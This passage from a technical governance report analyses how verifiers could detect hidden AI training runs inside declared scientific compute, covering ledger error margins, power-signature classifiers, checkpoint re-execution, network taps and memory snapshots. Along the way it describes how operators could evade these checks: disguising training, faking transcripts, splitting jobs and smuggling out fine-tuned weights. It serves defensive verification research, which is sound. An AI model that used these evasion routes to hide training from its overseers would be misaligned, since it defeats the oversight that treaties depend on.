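In the last row, the same 12.8% is more than 13 times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run and about three times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

A rule-maker can work backwards from this to a size limit for exempt runs. What matters for the limit is the smallest diversion that the verifier would reliably detect. In the worked case, that was 60% of the declared run if the errors in the ledger are independent and about 104% if they add up. So

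largest exempt run = hidden training the verifier must rule out / detectable share

If the rule must exclude 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden training, it could exempt runs of up to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the errors are independent, or 9.6 × 10²³ if they add up. The largest ESM3 model, at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be exempt under the first limit but not the second. To exclude 10²³ FLOP of hidden training, the limits would have to be a tenth as large, and even the worked case would be too large to exempt.

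With this quality of accounting, an exempt run can be about as large as the hidden run the verifier is worried about, but not much larger. Enforcing a rule that banned general-purpose training above 10²⁴ FLOP but exempted scientific runs of 10²⁵ would require other evidence. A large operator might keep better records, which would raise the permitted size, but an error with a common cause, such as a misjudged utilisation, would still grow in proportion to the campaign.

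The limit should also cover the campaign's total chip-hours, which in the worked case are 2.9 times what the main run needs. Otherwise, an operator that declared a small run but booked a huge sweep would have far more room for undeclared training than one would expect from the size of the run.

### Adding up sites and months

A training job can save its parameters, stop and resume weeks later, so an operator does not need to do all the computation in one month. If the worked case's gap recurred every month for a year, it would add up to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A test on the running total would detect a diversion of that size. But if monthly errors are independent, the smallest diversion the test would reliably detect over 12 months is about 525,000 chip-hours, or 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is three-quarters of the MIRI draft's limit.

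A country with several sites could divert more computing without being detected. Suppose it has ten facilities like the one in the worked case, and the verifier adds up their gaps for a year. The smallest diversion the verifier could detect is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if all the errors are independent, and 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the same error recurs at every site in every month.

One job could use all ten sites only through distributed training, in which separate data centres work on the same model. Scher and Thiergart expect that this could let several groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, and that anyone evading an international ban would have reason to use it. Shavit considers a government that forces several companies to contribute a small share of their chips each, and proposes that an international verifier monitor them all as if they were a single operator. For compute accounting,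 that means keeping a running total for each state as well as each site, and limiting the combined size of a state's exempt campaigns. Otherwise an operator could split one large exemption into ten small ones.

### Why the same computation buys more each year

Better training methods and better data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score, gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

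Patel and Han measured the improvement directly by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

The last column below shows how long each rate would take to make 1.35 × 10²³ FLOP as productive as 10²⁴ FLOP is today.

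| Source | Improvement per year | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 3.2 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7-fold | 2.0 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 1.1 (0.5 to never) |

These estimates may be out of date. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

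Loss also falls when a developer trains with more computation, so the trend in loss alone doesn't show that each FLOP now improves sevenfold faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of computing power all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a suggestion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. Because of the acceleration, a verifier should review its assumed rate often, but it should not put the factor of seven into its formulas.

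A small hidden job may also gain less than these trends imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with the older type of network they replaced. The older network needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. The paper estimates that all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 amount to less than a hundredfold for small runs, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold at the frontier. But the models trained for the paper had at most 29 million parameters. A hidden run of 10²³ FLOP would be closer in size to GPT-3 than to any of them, so it could probably use most of the gains.

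In an unregulated market, a hidden job of fixed size would fall behind because the computation in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Under a cap, the largest legal runs stop growing while the hidden job improves, unless the agreement also slows research, as the MIRI draft tries to do. Even then, much of the progress Patel and Han measured comes from datasets that anyone can already download.

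The size limit on exempt runs therefore has to fall over time. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the limit of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP drops below the worked case's 3.6 × 10²³ after about 17 months. An exemption that was safe when the agreement began would then no longer be safe, even if the operator's behaviour and the verifier's methods had not changed.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring declared facilities stays workable even as violations require less computation, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and can switch it off as a last resort. This holds for a check that identifies what each chip is doing, but not for accounting by subtraction, where the error is a percentage of everything the facility does.

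### Adapting a model that already exists

All the figures so far assume that the operator trains a model from scratch. It could instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, and train it further. Such models are already capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

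Training after pretraining can make a model much more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

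Olmo 3 gives a detailed public account of the computing time used in these later stages. The final runs for all stages after pretraining took about 210,000 chip-hours, roughly a sixth of what pretraining took. Development for the later stages took about 4.1 million more, but an operator copying a published method could skip much of that. The unexplained hours in the worked case would cover 45% of the final post-pretraining runs, which produced several models.

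The evidence for frontier models is thinner. A forum post, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, estimates that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in scale for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5, but these estimates don't come from the companies.

Smaller adaptations need very little computing time. Suppose an open-weight model uses 30 billion parameters on each token. Fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens of specialised text takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 126 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Reinforcement learning takes more, because the model has to generate its attempts before it learns from them. Each token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. Generation also uses chips inefficiently. At 10% utilisation overall, generating and training on 10 billion tokens would take about 6,700 chip-hours.

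The table compares these amounts with the worked case's standard error of 46,000 chip-hours, assuming independent errors. An amount must be at least about 3.3 standard errors to be detected reliably.

| Further training | Chip-hours | Standard errors | Would accounting notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | 126 | 0.003 | No |
| Reinforcement learning on 10 billion tokens | 6,700 | 0.15 | No |
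| MIRI draft's post-training limit, 10²³ FLOP | 70,200 | 1.5 | Less than half the time |
| Final runs for all later stages of Olmo 3 | 210,000 | 4.6 | Yes |
| As much computation as pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 2.1 million | 46 | Impossible on this cluster in a month |

Accounting can therefore rule out further training on the scale that the forum post attributes to frontier companies, but it can't detect ordinary fine-tuning. No realistic improvement would change this, because to detect the 126-hour job reliably, the verifier would need a standard error of 38 chip-hours in a month of 737,280. Shavit also leaves fine-tuning out of his proposal, since people can do it on small numbers of consumer chips, though he accepts that the results could be harmful.

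Limits based on pretraining loss have a similar weakness. Pachocki proposes that companies pace development with such limits, which would at least adjust for better pretraining methods. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

### Whether an overrun of less than twofold matters

Shavit's proposal has chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors later match to the operator's records. A snapshot from before the run reached the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped in time. He therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. He argues that missing a smaller violation may have limited consequences, because loss falls logarithmically at best as computation increases. A rule-maker that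 disagrees can halve the limit.

The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a rough test of this argument. They rise with the logarithm of training computation:

change in score = 0.168 × ln(ratio of computation)

Doubling the computation adds about 0.12 units. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so doubling equals two or three months of progress at the frontier. A company that trained a permitted general-purpose model with 1.9 times the allowed computation would gain a small, temporary advantage.

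So the argument is sound when the operator is already allowed to train a general-purpose model up to some limit and exceeds it once. It is much weaker for an exempt scientific run, because the hidden model is then a separate general-purpose model and should be compared with what the operator could have trained without approval. In the worked case, the unexplained computation is 13 times the MIRI draft's approval threshold. By the same formula, that factor is worth more than nine months of progress.

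The logarithm also applies only to training runs that differ in size alone. An operator that adds reinforcement learning to a strong open-weight model may gain far more capability than the extra computation suggests, as GPT-4o and o3 illustrate. Dangerous abilities may not emerge smoothly even when loss falls smoothly. Shavit notes that scaling laws cannot yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

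A verifier using accounting can also halve the limit on hidden training, but only by halving the size of the largest exempt run.

### Practical limits on a hidden job

Training a model takes more than chip-hours, but a site already equipped for training can easily meet most of the other requirements. At the common rate of 16 bytes per parameter, the 33-billion-parameter model would need about 540 gigabytes of memory for its parameters and the values used to update them. One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. Storing intermediate results takes more memory, but the unexplained hours are equivalent to 16 such servers running all month.

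Storing the data is not a major obstacle either. At 4 bytes each, 670 billion tokens take up 2.7 terabytes and fit on a single large drive. The finished model would be about 67 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and copying it out over an ordinary 1-gigabit connection would take nine minutes.

Network capacity is a more serious constraint if the job is spread over several sites. With 4 million tokens per step, 131 chips would finish a step about every 15 seconds. If two sites exchanged 67 gigabytes of updates after each step, they would need a link of about 35 gigabits per second, which would be conspicuous at a site declared to work alone. The operator could exchange updates less often, though this might make the model somewhat worse. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the traffic in and out of small groups of chips, so that they can run finished models but cannot take part in a large training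 run. But an exempt run needs fast links among all its chips, so the restriction would have to apply to traffic in and out of the whole cluster. It would hinder pooling chips across sites but would not stop a second job within one site.

The operator also has to get the hidden model right with few trials. If development took as much computing relative to the final run as it did in Olmo 3's pretraining, only about 31% of the unexplained hours would be left for the final run. That would be 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train a model with about 19 billion parameters on 375 billion tokens. The operator could reduce this loss by using a published method or by running trials at a facility too small to need declaring.

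People may be the hardest requirement to conceal. Someone has to prepare the data, start the job, fix it when it fails and falsify the ledger. The engineers who run the declared model may also notice that their chips are slower or busier than they should be. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. These measures may be less effective against a fine-tuning job of 126 chip-hours, which one person could run overnight on two servers.

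## Checks that can tell a second job from the declared one

All the checks so far compare totals, and two different jobs can have the same totals. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects totals to be too coarse to expose a government that cheats covertly, and argues that verifiers need evidence about individual pieces of work.

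The follow-up checks differ in how much access to the cluster they need. A sensor can record the pattern of a chip's power use from outside. Rerunning part of the training requires the operator's files but doesn't interrupt the working chips. Network limits need equipment between the servers, and some memory checks interrupt the chips. An operator could report the hours of a second job as idle time, part of the main run, failures or trials, and no single check covers all four.

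### Recognising training from its power pattern

A chip's power use rises and falls many times a second, in a pattern that depends on the work. Training repeats a cycle of a forward pass, a backward pass and a parameter update. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, needs only forward passes. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the parameter update was the easiest part of training to recognise. Memory speed probably limits the chip during the update, so the chip's power use drops briefly.

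Researchers clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200, a newer version of the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 language models, each during inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. On models it had not seen, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but keeping only one reading in 256 hardly affected the result, so simpler equipment might be enough. When the researchers disguised training as inference in four ways, the classifier caught at least 99% of it for three of the disguises. For the other, it caught 48% to 88%, which an extra test raised to at least 98%.

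In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detected training without a probe, using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took these readings once a second. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200, and included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at identifying whether a chip was training. It detected about 95% of disguised training on average when it had not been trained on that type of disguise, but only 43% to 87% when the disguise was designed using knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

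The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If all 1,024 chips in the worked case were doing permitted work other than training, it would flag about 31 of them at any moment, so a verifier would have to wait for repeated warnings from the same chip. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their results hold only if the operator can't alter the readings, replace them on the way to the verifier or swap the monitoring software. A separate probe avoids this dependence, but someone has to attach one to each chip and guard it.

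A meter for a whole building can't pick out individual chips, but it might detect the rhythm of a large training run. Thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues present a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated five-minute recordings with only two power readings a second, the program found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise escaped detection in 13% of simulated day-long runs, but in a small experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more computation.

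The researchers have not yet tested the program on a real facility. Their simulation of training power uses published measurements, but they had to build the simulation of inference themselves and have not compared it with real readings. The program can also mistake other regular loads, such as a power controller or a server that processes requests in batches, for training.

### Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work

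A classifier needs examples of training, including any disguised forms the verifier can think of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* instead records the chip's current during declared work and flags anything that looks different, so it needs no such examples.

The declared work in this experiment was inference with a small language model, plus idle time, on one H200. The monitor detected 188 hidden training episodes, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. It also flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of each type of disguised training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle. Inference made up less than half an hour of the declared work, so the test gives little evidence of how often the monitor would raise false alarms at a busy facility.

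An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor reacted as strongly to non-AI work as to training. That is acceptable under an agreement that requires the operator to declare all work.

The recordings are the weak point, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes them. If the recordings leave out a declared workload, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms while that workload runs, and the verifier will notice the mistake. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. Hidden training then raises no extra alarms, and the verifier sees what it would expect from an honest operator.

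The paper therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In one test, a monitor based on a few minutes of inference flagged 29% of the same work on other days. The verifier should also start some training itself to check that the monitor detects it. This training has to closely resemble the declared work, because a monitor that catches obvious training can still miss training that is harder to distinguish.

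### When the declared work is itself training

None of these four studies tested whether a detector could find a training job hidden beside declared training. Their detectors mostly have to distinguish training from inference, idle time or work unrelated to AI. Both classifiers would correctly label an exempt protein model's run as training, but that would not tell a verifier whether it was the only training job.

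Recordings of declared training raise a similar problem, because in the H200 experiment even a small share of training in the recordings could make the monitor miss other training. All the training in that experiment used the same small model, so a protein model and a language model might be easier to tell apart. But if both were transformers of the same shape, the chips would do almost the same arithmetic in the same order, and the two power patterns might hardly differ.

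The building-level simulation comes closest to testing for a second job alongside a declared one, because it included small training jobs in the background. Together these jobs used a tenth of the peak power, and the program had to find a much larger run. In the worked case, however, the declared run is the large one, and a hidden job that used the unexplained hours would occupy about an eighth of the cluster. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that permitted training would also trigger their detector, and that it cannot identify which run a rhythm belongs to.

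Two jobs may have different rhythms. The declared run completes a step every 1.78 seconds, while a hidden job on 131 chips would take about 15 seconds per step, which is slower than any rhythm the program searched for. A verifier could use longer recordings to search for slower rhythms, but would then have to rule out other causes, such as regular saving or the declared model's own evaluations.

A controlled test could show whether any of these methods work for exempt training. The verifier would record the declared protein model running alone, then run a small language model beside it and check whether the monitor's output changes. Baker and colleagues propose a related check, in which the verifier compares each job's power pattern with the pattern expected from the declared code. They warn that an operator might be able to fit a job into fewer chip-hours without changing its power pattern,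 and recommend research on this.

Until someone does such tests, power patterns are useful mainly when the operator says that a chip is not training. In the worked case, this applies to the 110,000 idle chip-hours, the 94,480 unexplained ones if the operator says the chips were idle, and perhaps 30,000 spent waiting after failures, which together make up about 32% of the month. The other 68% is the main run, the trials and the work repeated after failures, where a verifier would expect to see training anyway.

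### Rerunning parts of the declared training

Re-execution can show whether the declared training took place. In Shavit's version, the operator keeps a transcript of the run's settings, the order of the data and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the earlier one on trusted chips using the data listed for that stretch, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

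The two results will rarely be identical. Computers round the results of calculations, and chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so even two honest runs slowly drift apart. The verifier therefore accepts the segment if

√(sum of squared differences between the parameters) < tolerance

The tolerance depends on the hardware and on the number of steps in the segment. If it is too small, honest operators will fail the check, and if it is too large, a false segment may pass. The verifier can set the tolerance by rerunning the same segment several times and measuring how much the results vary. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

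The operator also has to commit to the data order before training starts, by giving the verifier a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file would change the code, but the verifier can't reconstruct the file from it. The order should be verifiably random, so that the data can't be arranged to lead the model towards parameters the operator prepared elsewhere. Shavit would also require the starting parameters to come from a known random-number generator. Otherwise an operator could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended.

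Re-execution, combined with a check of the data, catches an operator that trains a language model and declares it as a protein model. If the transcript lists protein sequences, training on them will not reproduce the language model's checkpoints. If it lists the text the operator really used, the data check will show that the text is not protein sequences. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing how often each token appears with what the verifier would expect, tracing a random sample of the data to its source, and asking an AI model to inspect the data. For a protein dataset, the verifier could look up the sampled sequences in public archives.

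### How many segments to rerun

Suppose the operator falsified a share *f* of the main run, meaning that it skipped the declared training in those segments and used the hours for something else. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, the sampling formula from the sweep audit becomes

segments = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

The table applies this to the worked case, with either 500 or 5,000 equally spaced checkpoints.

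| False share of the main run | FLOP freed for other work | Segments to rerun | Chip-hours with 500 checkpoints | Chip-hours with 5,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 × 10²² | 29 | 14,700 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 1.8 × 10²² | 59 | 29,800 | 3,000 |
| 2.8% | 1.0 × 10²² | 107 | 54,100 | 5,400 |
| 1% | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 299 | 151,200 | 15,100 |

The verifier would have to rerun 107 segments to rule out enough false training to reach the MIRI draft's threshold for approval. That takes 21% as much computing time as the main run if there are 500 checkpoints, and 2% if there are 5,000, because each segment is then a tenth as long. The number of segments depends only on the share of training that is false, so a larger run needs more only if the verifier wants to detect the same absolute amount. Finding 10²² FLOP of false training in a run 100 times as large would take about 10,800 segments.

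Saving more checkpoints reduces the computing needed for reruns but delays the operator's training run. If each save paused the cluster for 18 seconds, as Lablup estimated for its own training run, 5,000 saves would use 25,600 chip-hours. Saving and rerunning together use the fewest chip-hours at about 2,300 checkpoints, or one every six and a half minutes. The total is then 23,500 chip-hours, or 9% of the main run. Shavit argues that operators would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. Software that saves checkpoints in the background would reduce the overhead.

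Storing 2,300 checkpoints would also take up to about 1,100 terabytes, because each checkpoint of the declared model takes up to 480 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. To reduce this, the operator could send the hashes during training, let the verifier choose its sample every day, and then delete most of the checkpoints that the verifier had not chosen.

### What reruns can miss

Researchers have found ways to fake transcripts that passed the original version of this test. Shavit concludes that reliable methods may be a long way off, since a government might use more computing to produce a fake than the real training took. Baker and colleagues list further tests that make faking harder. These check whether, as is normal in training, the model does slightly better on data it has just seen, its parameters don't jump abruptly between checkpoints, and its performance improves at a fairly predictable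 rate.

Such tests take little enough computation to run on every checkpoint. This matters if an operator joins parts of different runs into one transcript, because the only false segment may be the one at the join, and a random sample would probably miss it. The verifier can also keep some tests secret. The operator has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will use, or what better tests may exist a year later.

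A protein model that learns from a fixed dataset is relatively easy to check. In some forms of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data during training, so the operator can't commit to the data order in advance. The verifier would also have to check how the model generated the data.

Reruns are most useful for the trials, where the verifier can sample whole entries as in the sweep audit, and for parts of the main run that may never have taken place. But a trial that the operator files twice under different names will pass both times, so the verifier also has to look for near-duplicates. Code padded with unnecessary operations can also pass, and Baker and colleagues consider such padding one of the hardest forms of overstatement to counter.

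Even if every segment passes, the chips may have done other work between the declared steps. Timing the steps limits this but doesn't rule it out. Reruns also don't cover hours that the operator reports as idle or lost to failures.

### Keeping the operator's secrets

A rerun requires the operator's code, data and parameters, which may be the operator's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes doing the rerun on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The operator at first hands over only hashes of the files. Later it loads the files into the cluster, where software confirms that they match the hashes and reruns the chosen segments. The verifier learns only whether the checks succeeded.

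Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the chips, while the operator supervises their use and controls everything that leaves the room. With 2,300 checkpoints, 64 H100s could rerun the 107 segments in about eight days if they worked as efficiently as the original cluster. The chips should be the same model as the operator's, because different hardware produces different rounding errors.

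Cankaya doubts that two rival governments could agree to trust the same chip, so his design gives each side its own simple devices to calculate and compare hashes, and isolates the powerful chips that do the reruns. Confidentiality may be less of an obstacle for a protein model than for a frontier language model, since much of the data is already public, but a drug company that has paid to sequence its own organisms might still want to keep that data confidential.

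### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

Network limits can prevent some hidden training instead of detecting it afterwards. The main run needs fast links between all 128 servers, but most trials don't. For example, a trial with 3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about 32 hours on a single eight-chip server. The verifier could therefore keep the links between servers slow during the trials and speed them up for the ten days of the main run.

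A server working on its own all month at 40% utilisation would do only 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's threshold for approval. It would need more than 16 months to use as many chip-hours as the ledger leaves unexplained. The same limit could apply to servers that the operator reports as idle or under repair.

If each server could exchange only 10 megabytes a second with the rest of the cluster, the data for a 20-billion-token trial would still arrive in about half an hour, at one byte per amino acid. But one full update to a 33-billion-parameter language model would take almost two hours to send, compared with 15 seconds for a training step on 131 chips. Smaller or less frequent updates would reduce the delay, so the limit would slow a job spread over many servers but not prevent it. The operator would also have to ask for an exception whenever a trial needed the whole cluster.

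The main run cannot use slow links, so the verifier would need to examine the traffic with network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing between servers. A link may carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect taps to keep only random samples or process the data immediately. Tapping the links between chips inside a server would be much harder, because those links are faster and the chip maker's designs are proprietary.

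In Cankaya's system, the taps give the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the operator stores the data. The verifier later picks samples, and the operator has to rerun the declared work in an isolated room to show that it would have produced the same traffic. Updates to a hidden language model would not match any declared work, even if that work was also training. This makes the method more promising than power patterns for checking exempt runs. However, Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to prove from network data that a cluster ran only the declared code, and Cankaya's design is still a working draft. He thinks governments and companies would accept the system only if it cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%.

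Taps between servers would miss a job that ran inside a single server. A single server would be too slow to train a large model from scratch, but it could fine-tune an existing one.

### Checking what is in memory

Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, take snapshots of memory at random moments and record a hash of each. A training job has to keep its parameters in memory while it runs, so the snapshots would capture a hidden model too. The parameters of a hidden language model would not match anything in the protein model's transcript, so this check also works when the declared work is training.

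This check would need few inspections. Shavit uses an example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days. If a hidden job had occupied 131 chips all month, about 12% of the cluster's 1,024 chips would hold at least one snapshot of it, and inspecting 24 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding one. If the operator had spread the same job evenly over all the chips, about 32% of them would hold a snapshot, and inspecting eight would be enough for the same chance.

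The firmware is hard to trust. It has to find the parameters in memory, and the operator must not be able to switch it off or feed it false data. Baker and colleagues describe the record of such security features as mixed at best, since individual researchers with small budgets have defeated products from large companies. Shavit therefore relies on physical inspections to find signs of tampering.

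Scientific facilities pose another problem because they may use the same chips for conventional simulations, such as Shavit's example of climate modelling. Shavit sees no straightforward way for the firmware to tell such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from snapshots. A power classifier might help. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 runs of scientific computing in their data, and their classifier performs best at telling training from other work.

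For chips the operator reports as idle, Baker and colleagues suggest a simpler test. The verifier sends enough random data to fill most of the memory and then asks for it back. If the chips return the data correctly, they had little room for anything else at that moment. The verifier would have to repeat the test at unpredictable times and make sure the chips weren't keeping the data on a nearby drive.

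### Checking storage and outgoing files

The total amount of stored data would not reveal a hidden job, because the text for the 33-billion-parameter model and one checkpoint would take up about 3 terabytes, compared with about 1,100 for the declared run's checkpoints if the operator kept them all. The verifier would need a list of all the files, giving each file's hash and the declared job it belongs to. Any file the operator couldn't explain would go to the isolated cluster for examination.

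The amount of data the chips read is more informative. At one byte per amino acid, the main run reads 2 terabytes of training data, and 400 trials of 20 billion tokens each add a combined 8 terabytes. The hidden job would read about 2.7 terabytes of text, adding 27% to the total. The declared code may read the same data more than once, so the verifier should measure how much it reads while timing it.

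The verifier could also control the cluster's connection to the outside, since an operator training a hidden language model has to bring text in and get the finished model out. The declared protein model takes up 60 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers and the hidden one about 67, so a verifier who expected only one model to leave would notice twice as much data going out. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying drives out. These measures would be less effective against fine-tuning, because some methods change only a small fraction of a model's parameters, and the operator would need to get only those changes out.
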